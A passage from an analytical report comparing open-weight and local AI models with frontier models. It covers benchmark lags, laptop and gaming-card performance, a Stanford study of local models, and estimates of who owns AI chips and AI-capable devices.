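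The lag also depends on the kind of task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, averaged four benchmarks of agent work, such as fixing software and researching on the web, and ran most of the tests themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills on narrow tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI has a cyber index and a test of whether models understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

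| Tester | Task | Open model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent work | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent work | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Longer cyber attacks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
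| Epoch AI | Furniture photos | Best open models | About 7 months |

The lag tends to be longer on long or unusual tasks than on the broad indexes. In cyber skills, it has been shrinking from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

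A model may be capable enough to cause a particular kind of harm even if it still trails the most capable models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users to create working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

### Two years on a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) instead holds the hardware nearly constant. It identifies the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at five or more tokens a second. That laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout.

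| Date | Model | Approximate size when quantized | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 40 GB | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 40 GB | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 63 GB | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81 GB | 47 |

The jump to 33 came with gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with only 5 billion active parameters that was also trained to reason at length before answering. The fall from 16 to 14 is an error in the series, because Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the laptop in March 2025 and should have remained the series' entry for that month.

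The article describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on such an index does not mean twice the ability of a 10. Comparing the laptop model's score with those of other models is more useful. At the end of April 2026, the best open models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The laptop model was 13 points behind GPT-5.5, the frontier model.

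The score of 47 is too high for a laptop, because Artificial Analysis tested the full-precision model on a host's servers, whereas the laptop version stores most of its weights at about 2 bits. The article estimates that 4-bit storage lowers a typical model's score by 1 to 3 points and that the loss here is slightly larger, but it didn't test this. A safer figure is the 46 that Qwen3.6 27B scored. That model takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it also fits on a gaming card, and the expensive laptop's extra memory adds almost nothing to the index score.

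### What share of questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested how often a local model could replace a hosted one. They collected about a million questions, half of them prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning questions in subjects such as physics and mathematics. About 38,500 were multiple-choice questions from two exam-style tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They put the questions to more than 20 local models (defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters) and profiled eight kinds of chip.

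The exam and reasoning questions came with reference answers. Most chat prompts have no single right answer, so the researchers had GPT-4o compare each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A local model passed if its reply won or tied.

The study has two headline results, 71.3% for the best single model and 88.7% for the best of many. If *c(m, q)* is 1 when model *m* answers question *q* correctly and 0 otherwise, they correspond to

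$$\text{best single} = \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_q c(m,q), \qquad \text{best of many} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_m c(m,q).$$

To reach 88.7%, a user would need all the models on disk and a way to tell which one to trust on each question without the answer key. Picking the best of many answers also raises the score through luck. If twenty models guessed at random among ten options, at least one would be right on about 88% of questions (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Real models don't guess at random and often make the same mistakes, so luck adds less to their combined score, though it always adds some.

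On three of the four question sets, the best of the local models scored higher than the cloud models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to having more than 20 local models to choose from and only three closed ones. But the cloud scores on those sets exactly match those of the best single closed model, so the comparison seems to be between many local models and one closed model.

The study also gives a lower total of 80.7%, which the researchers use when they simulate energy savings. This is the average of two figures in an appendix, the shares of chat prompts (98.4%) and reasoning questions (63.0%) that at least one local model solved. The main text gives 88.3% for reasoning questions.

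The 71.3% scored by gpt-oss-120b is a better guide to what one person could run. It matches the unweighted average of the model's scores on the four sets: 88.9% on chat, 64.9% on reasoning, and 80.4% and 51.5% on the two exams. The exams make up half of that average but contain under 4% of the questions. If each question counted equally, the model's score would be about 76%.

The best single model in 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 23.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.7% in 2024. Part of the rise comes from a bigger machine, because the researchers paired Mixtral with a 24 GB graphics card and gpt-oss-120b with a 128 GB Mac. The effect is small, though, since the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss fits on a 24 GB card and averages 66.7%.

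### Does passing mean matching the frontier?

Closed models' scores on the same tests help check what a pass means. The scores below come from an appendix and differ by a few points from those in the main text.

| Model | Chat, won or tied | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 66.5% |
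| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 51.8% |

On chat, gpt-oss-120b did better than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was 18 points ahead on the reasoning questions. The chat comparison can't rank strong models, partly because it counts ties as passes. A model exactly as good as the reference would pass all of the ties and half of the other cases, so frequent ties raise every score. The judge also grades open-ended replies partly on conciseness and creativity, which have little to do with how hard a problem a model can solve.

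The chat result does show that a good local model can handle most everyday requests. Nearly half of the chat prompts (47%) concerned arts, design, sports, entertainment and media. The subject of a question matters less than its difficulty. At least one local model passed on 99% of the chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but on only 41% of the reasoning questions in the same field. In a smaller set of reasoning problems sorted by difficulty, 16.5% were beyond nearly all local models.

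All of these tests use single questions with a single reply. Longer tasks, such as planning a trip over twenty messages or finding and fixing a fault in a large program, require a model to keep track of earlier steps and recover from its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct errors completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Small differences in accuracy on single questions can therefore lead to large differences on long tasks.

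### Phones and agent tasks

The appendices of the same study contain small tests of phones and of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps.

On an iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits answered 38.0% of a sample of simple questions correctly. The same model scored 44.5% on a Mac at the same nominal precision. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the gap to the phone's cruder quantization method and limited memory. The other two models they tested on the phone scored 32.0% and 28.5%.

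Where memory allows, a bigger model at lower precision is usually better than a smaller one at higher precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and so did going from 8 to 4. Reducing Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0%, which was still slightly higher than Qwen3-4B's score at 16 bits.

To test agents, the researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 80 from Terminal-Bench 2, in which a model uses a computer's command line. They ran the same open models on a Mac and on a server with eight H100 chips.

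| Test | Model | Server | Mac |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-30B | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | gpt-oss-120b | 30.4% | 28.2% |

The Mac versions lost little accuracy but took 10 to 15 times as long in most cases. The accuracy loss is exactly 2.2 points in all four rows, which is surprisingly regular given margins of error of about 2 to 4 points. The test included no closed models, so it shows how moving an open model to a Mac affects accuracy and speed, but not how the model compares with the frontier. The researchers call the test a sanity check.

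The absolute scores are probably too low. Kimi K2.5 scored 29.1% on the server, but *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2*, which draws on the benchmark's leaderboard, lists it at 50.8%. An agent's score depends heavily on the harness, the program that gives the model tools and instructions and controls when it stops.

### Scores on agent tasks in late 2026

Local models improved a lot on agent work during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on its index of agent tasks, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort, which scored 46. Qwen3.8 27B followed in August and takes up about 14 GB at 4 bits per weight. Alibaba reports that it solved 73.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.4% for Qwen3.6 27B, and scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. Qubrid, a company that hosts models, notes that several of the headline numbers come from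 Alibaba's own tests.

Artificial Analysis tested the model independently, but the company had already made its Intelligence Index harder, so the new scores cannot be compared with those in the laptop series. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, scores 46 on the older version and 38 on the newer one. The table combines scores from Willison, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, and a commenter in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*.

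| Model | Smallest practical machine | Intelligence Index, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 GB gaming card | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 128 GB laptop, at about 2 bits | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 512 GB Mac Studio | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | Beyond a gaming card or laptop | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 57 |

The Decoder gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 rather than 53, so differences of a point or two mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer at the frontier. Alibaba's largest model ranked fifth overall with 58, which puts the model running on a gaming card more than 6 points behind the leaders. The 128 GB laptop again had no advantage, and Qwen3.8 27B also beat every open model with 40 to 150 billion parameters.

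By November the frontier had advanced, with releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Local models had advanced less. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses a newer scale called the Progress Index, Nanbeige4.3-33B led with 306 points and Qwen3.8 27B scored 303. Very small models had improved more. K2 Horizon 7B, whose weights need 3.5 GB at 4 bits, scored 263, above Gemma 4 31B at 254. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, which covers the size class closest to what a 128 GB machine can run, lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Ling-3.0-flash-VL as the leaders.

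These scores don't measure how long the work takes on a home machine. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the tests in the April index. An M4 Max running a 15 GB model writes at most about 36 tokens a second, so writing that many one request at a time would take a month. Turning reasoning off saves most of that time but lowers the score. Qwen3.8 27B drops from 303 to 262, about the level of the 7-billion-parameter model.

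Long agent tasks also require models to process a lot of text. The Decoder reports that on a test of office work, Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and processed 15 times as many input tokens because the test resends the whole conversation at each step. A data centre handles this easily, but *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that text generation on a laptop slows by 30 to 50% once the context exceeds about 10,000 tokens.

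### Benchmark tuning and missing tools

Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model much more useful. The questions in public benchmarks are known, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. For agents, Cloutier and colleagues describe developers building practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, so its four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. It considers small open models especially likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks.

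Uneven scores may be a sign that a model was tuned to a particular benchmark. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, compared with 60% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude 77%. The difference could also arise because training a small model to reason helps it solve science problems but can't supply facts that it has no room to store.

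Small models are weak on factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 scored −10, Qwen3.5 27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, even though the three were level on the overall index. Qwen's larger version, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. A user who replaces GPT-5 with one of the small models will therefore get many more confident errors about obscure facts.

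Web search can fill some of these gaps. Hosted assistants usually come with search, a place to run code and a way to read files, while a person who downloads a model gets only the weights and has to add the rest. Free programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent supply much of it, though the search company can see what a local model searches for. No model had tools in the Stanford study's single-question tests, which puts the closed models at a disadvantage because people normally use them with search.

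The product built around a model can matter more than the model's benchmark score. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the agent benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, but most experts found Claude the more reliable agent, partly because Anthropic had put more work into its harness. Kimi K3 may also outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on these tests, yet the analysts still prefer Fable for their daily work. If a very large open model is less useful than its scores suggest, a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card probably lags by more than the five to ten months estimated from the scores.

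## Counts of who owns the chips and servers

Local models need hardware to run on, so counting that hardware gives an upper limit on how much inference can bypass the serving companies. Counts of data-centre chips are fairly good, counts of company servers are patchy, and counts of home computers with enough memory to run these models are poor.

### How Epoch AI infers who owns the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves are easy to assign to an owner, because through 2025 both companies rented out time on them but didn't sell them. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to assign, because many reach their final owner through companies that assemble servers.

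Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the top five accounted for slightly over half. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, who put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 21% and Meta's at 11%. It then compares those estimates with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

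Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, the correction is

$$\frac{\text{share of chips}}{\text{share of revenue}} = \frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With *h* at about a half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this adds 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' count.

Epoch AI uses a different method for CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave publishes the electrical power of its data centres, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides this power by the consumption of each type of chip, adds chips waiting for installation, and arrives at about 520,000 chips. As a check, it calculated that the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's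 actual revenue of $5.1 billion. There is no equally direct check on the split between hyperscalers, which relies on analysts' estimates mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

### What H100-equivalents hide

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i \text{number of chips}_i \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit speed of chip}_i}{\text{peak 8-bit speed of an H100}}$$

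Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million.

The unit measures arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip writes text for a small number of users. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, which restricted arithmetic speed more tightly than bandwidth. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it reads its memory about 20% faster and can write an answer for one user at least as quickly. The count therefore probably understates how much inference Chinese companies' H20s can do. Huawei's chips may be less useful for inference than the count suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns that their rated speed may not match their performance in practice.

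### The five largest owners

At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI counts, up from 63% in early 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the share only as "more than 60%", but the holdings it lists for the five companies total about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 71% of the world total of roughly 20 million.

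| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | 1% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% |

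The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Tesla's figure comes from the company and covers only chips for research and training in September 2025.

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, but Nvidia's accounts provide some indication of the picture in 2026. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter from August to October. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a category that combines AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Revenue from this combined category grew by 195% in a year, while total data-centre revenue grew by 110%, so the category's share must have risen from about 31% to 44%.

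This big shift doesn't show that the hyperscalers' 71% has fallen. Nvidia's sales leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia also seems to define "hyperscale" more broadly than Epoch AI does. The growth rates imply that hyperscale customers provided 69% of data-centre revenue in autumn 2025, while Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at somewhat over 55% for the year.

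Even a real fall in the hyperscalers' share would not necessarily mean more private inference. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to buy about a gigawatt of Google-designed chips in 2026, or roughly 600,000 TPUv7s. That would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Ownership would move from the cloud companies to Anthropic, but Anthropic would still see every request run on those chips.

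### Who owns the other 29%

Less than half of the 29% of AI computing power outside the hyperscalers is in companies' own buildings. The rest includes chips that CoreWeave rents to developers such as OpenAI and chips that xAI uses to train and serve its Grok models. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of other neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips it could not assign to a named owner.

The Chinese row covers companies based in mainland China and does not imply state ownership. Epoch AI doesn't split the row by company, so the data don't show how many of the chips run public services and how many sit in private server rooms. The row also omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Most smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they probably belong in the "everyone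 else" row.

Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support. This share overstates government ownership, because companies own most of the projects, according to Epoch AI, and many of those companies are neoclouds. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations of these customers. Governments do own some chips, including those in the supercomputers of the American national laboratories, which also run physics simulations and other scientific work.

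Epoch AI has no figure for companies that buy chips to run models themselves, for control or privacy, but a rough limit can be worked out from the table. If other neoclouds own half of the 3.2 million H100-equivalents in the last row, 1.6 million remain for companies, governments, research bodies and smugglers together, or 8% of the world total. Subtracting the low estimate for smuggled chips reduces this to between 6 and 7%, and subtracting the high estimate would leave nothing. The half is a guess based on Epoch AI's cautious "may own a majority", so the true figure could be a few points higher. Even so, a single-digit share fits the ownership data much better than 29%.

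Self-hosting on rented machines is invisible in these data, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company.

### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved a large amount of computing power from one developer to another without changing the ownership counts.

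Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the updated figures below.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
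| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The share of running chips used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depends partly on how long it takes to install a chip. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three months, only the 16 million sold by September were running. If it takes six months, the number falls to 12 million. The three companies together used about 3.5 million, which is 22% of the running total with a three-month delay and 30% with a six-month delay. The chips on which cloud companies serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers may add as much as 5 percentage points.

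The five developers together used 38 to 51% of the working total. The remainder has many uses other than hidden private inference. Meta uses chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and Google rents a large part of its own to cloud customers. Smaller developers, hosts of open-weight models, image generators and robotics companies need chips too. Epoch AI does not attempt to divide the remainder among these uses.

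Much of the computing power in use doesn't go to inference either. OpenAI, which runs the most widely used AI service, split its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025. Its inference therefore used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 to 7% of the chips running worldwide, to serve around a billion users. This suggests that private servers with a few percent of the world's chips could in principle handle a lot of inference.

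### Servers sold to companies

Server makers deal more directly with ordinary corporate buyers than Nvidia does. Dell (2026) reports earning $22.0 billion from AI servers between August and October 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It had another $132.3 billion in unfilled orders and more than 7,500 customers for its "AI factories", which are packages of AI servers, storage and software.

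The revenue figure is almost useless as a measure of on-premises inference. Dell's *Record Results Reflect Compounding Advantages*, which covers the previous quarter, lists neoclouds, sovereign projects and enterprises as sources of demand but does not divide the revenue between them. Dell also says that it vets orders for the customer's access to capital, land and power, a check better suited to customers building data centres than to a company buying two servers for its own offices. Adding Dell's revenue to Nvidia's would count chips twice, because Dell's AI servers mostly contain Nvidia chips that Nvidia has already counted.

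The number of customers is more informative. It rose from 5,000 to 6,500 in one quarter and passed 7,500 in the next. Suppose almost all of them are ordinary companies and each has bought one server with eight data-centre chips for $500,000, the price assumed in the break-even table. Their purchases would come to about $3.8 billion, or a sixth of Dell's AI revenue for one quarter. Thousands of organisations could therefore own a machine that runs a trillion-parameter model and barely show up in the revenue or in Epoch AI's ownership data. These buyers matter for oversight out of proportion to their spending, because each runs models itself instead of going through a serving company.

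HPE, another large server maker, sells mostly through resellers, who tend to supply ordinary businesses. Burke (2026) reports in *HPE CEO Antonio Neri On 'Amazing' Channel Performance* that resellers and other partners accounted for 68% of HPE's revenue in the quarter to October, and for 63% in the segment that includes cloud and AI. Partner sales in that segment had doubled in a year. But the segment also sells conventional servers, which companies were replacing in large numbers in 2026. At Dell, revenue from traditional servers and networking grew by 235%, almost as fast as revenue from AI servers. Some of the new machines may run small models on their ordinary processors, but most will run databases and websites.

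### The shrinking on-premises share of data centres

A longer series from Synergy Research Group covers data centres of every kind. *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the on-premises share of the world's capacity at 32% at the end of 2025, down from 56% in 2018. Two earlier releases, Synergy Research Group (2023) and *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025), give figures for years in between.

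| Date | Hyperscale operators | Colocation | On-premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Early 2025 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| End of 2025 | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 2031, forecast | 67% | 14% | 19% |

Colocation means space in a shared building where customers install their own machines. The 14% for 2031 is 100% minus the other two forecasts.

On-premises capacity can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. Synergy Research Group expects hyperscale capacity to more than triple by 2031 while its share rises from 48% to 67%, which means total capacity would grow by a factor of at least 3 × 48/67, or 2.1. On-premises capacity would then grow by more than a quarter in six years, because 19% of the 2031 total is about 1.3 times as much as 32% of today's. Synergy says on-premises capacity had hardly grown for a long period and that generative AI has given it "something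 of a boost".

The 32% is far too high as an estimate for AI because it includes every company server room that handles payroll, email and stock control, most of which contain no AI chips. It also leaves out some servers that companies control. A bank that keeps its own AI servers in a colocation building controls them as fully as it would in its head office, but Synergy counts them under colocation. Adding the whole colocation share would overcount, because neoclouds also rent space in these buildings. Synergy's series is good evidence that companies in general are moving out of their own server rooms, but much weaker evidence about the companies that are buying AI servers to put in them.

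### Gaming cards, Macs and AI PCs

Epoch AI counts only data-centre chips, so its figures leave out gaming cards, Macs and laptops. Hundreds of millions of personal computers can run some model, and many phones and PCs now come with a small one built in. Far fewer can run a model with 30 billion parameters, about the size of the best local models in the tests described earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 15 to 25 GB of memory.

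| Machine | Memory | Room for 30 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most gaming cards | 8–16 GB | No |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 or 4090 | 24 GB | Barely, with short texts |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Yes |
| PC with Microsoft's minimum for the "Copilot+" label | 16 GB | No |
| Entry-level Mac laptop | 16 GB or less | No |
| Cheapest Mac Studio in late 2026 | 36 GB | Yes |

Nvidia doesn't publish sales of cards by memory size, but they can be roughly estimated from its revenue. secwatch.observer lists $8.2 billion for "edge computing" in the quarter to October 2026. This and data-centre revenue make up Nvidia's total revenue, so the edge figure must include gaming cards of every price, professional workstations, chips for cars and everything else. The RTX 5090 launched at a retail price of $1,999. If Nvidia receives about $1,500 of that and the cards bring in a tenth of its edge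 revenue, it sells about 550,000 a quarter, or 2.2 million a year. Both the $1,500 and the tenth are guesses. The world buys well over 200 million PCs a year, so even twice as many cards would go into no more than about 2% of them.

However, these cards are not negligible when counted in H100-equivalents. An RTX 5090 has about two fifths of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so a year's sales of 2.2 million would come to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than CoreWeave's stock at the end of 2025. But the cards are in separate homes, have 32 GB of memory each, and mostly serve one person at a time, so they cannot produce anything like CoreWeave's output.

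Counting graphics cards misses computers that can run a model from ordinary memory. Many gaming PCs have 32 GB of memory, enough for llama.cpp to run a 30-billion-parameter model. Typical PC memory can be read at about 90 GB per second, which limits a dense model of this size to 6 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could reach 60 tokens a second. Several times more machines can hold such a model than there are suitable graphics cards, though processing a long prompt is slow without a graphics card.

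High-memory Macs are harder to count, because Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018 and has never broken them down by memory. Their prices suggest they are a small minority of Macs. The long delivery times of 2026 are consistent with this, since even a product that sells in modest numbers can have a backlog.

"AI PC" usually means a computer with a neural processing unit, a low-power processor for running small models. Sales of AI PCs are a poor measure of how many computers can run larger models, because the label doesn't require enough memory. In *Agents at the Edge*, a presentation by the market research firm IDC, Mainelli and Ma (2026) concede that the first wave of such hardware "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They blame operating-system makers who promised too much, software companies that ignored the new processors, savings that never appeared, and cloud models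 that remained vastly better. The admission is more credible because IDC sells research to the device industry. Mainelli and Ma see AI agents as a second chance for the PC, with a larger role for graphics cards and ordinary processors. They expect devices to coordinate the work and send the heavy reasoning to the cloud.

Each of these hardware counts is an upper bound on use, and a very loose one for home machines. Someone who generates 100,000 tokens a day on an M4 Max, at 27 tokens a second, uses it for about an hour, or 4% of the day. Most owners of such computers bought them for games, video or programming and may never load a language model. Cloud companies have a strong reason to keep their chips busy, and Epoch AI assumes 80% utilisation when it checks CoreWeave's revenue. At that rate, one rented chip runs for as many hours a day as about twenty home machines used for an hour each.

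## Models built into phones, laptops and browsers

Apple, Google and Microsoft supply small models with their operating systems and browsers, so owners of recent phones and laptops, unlike owners of gaming cards, often don't have to find and install a model themselves. Apps use these models to shorten messages or tidy up dictation, and the device's owner may not know a language model is involved.

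### What each company ships

| Where | Built-in model | Parameters | Main requirements | Typical local tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhones, iPads and Macs | AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | iPhone 15 Pro or later, or a Mac with an M1 chip or later | Summaries, proofreading |
| Apple's most powerful devices | AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1–4 billion active | 12 GB of memory | Dictation, natural-sounding voices |
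| High-end Android phones | Gemini Nano | About 2 or 4 billion in the newest version | 12 GB of memory for the newest features | Cleaning up voice typing |
| Chrome on computers | Gemini Nano | About 2 or 4 billion | Over 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory | Scam detection, summaries |
| Windows | Phi Silica | 3.3 billion at launch | A Copilot+ PC or a recent Nvidia card | Summaries, rewriting |
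| Edge on computers | Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | A capable graphics card | Writing help on websites |

Apple built its current models with Google. The 20-billion-parameter model takes up 5 GB if Apple stores its weights at about 2 bits each, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes for the previous generation. That is a lot for a phone with 12 GB of memory, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, the slower memory that also holds photos and apps.

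An ordinary mixture-of-experts model can switch experts at every token, and a phone cannot load them from flash storage fast enough to keep up. Apple's model instead selects a set of experts after processing the prompt and changes the selection only occasionally while generating text. The phone loads the selected experts into memory alongside others that are always active. At 2 bits each, 4 billion active parameters need about 1 GB of memory.

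According to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026), only iPhones with 12 GB of memory can run every feature. The iPhone 15 Pro and the whole iPhone 16 range get the standard features, and the ordinary iPhone 15 and older models get none.

On Android, Google supplies Gemini Nano as a shared model that phone makers can build in. ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026) lists Samsung's Galaxy S and Z series and high-end phones from Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp among the devices that have it. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4, a model family that Google also publishes as open weights (Chou and Chang, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, 2026).

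In August 2026 only seven phones, four from Google and three from Samsung, supported the Nano 4 model, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). The Samsung phones did not yet have Rambler, a feature that turns rambling speech into clean text. In November Google brought Rambler to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and a Motorola model, according to Thirumalai's announcement, *Gemini Intelligence* (2026).

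Before downloading a model, Chrome runs a short graphics test to choose between a version with about 4 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*. Slower computers can run a model on the CPU if they meet separate requirements, and the rest get no model. Chrome needs 22 GB of free storage (Google, 2024), although the model takes up much less. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reports that Chrome has been downloading models of up to 4 GB in the background since 2024, and that many users noticed only after the press covered it.

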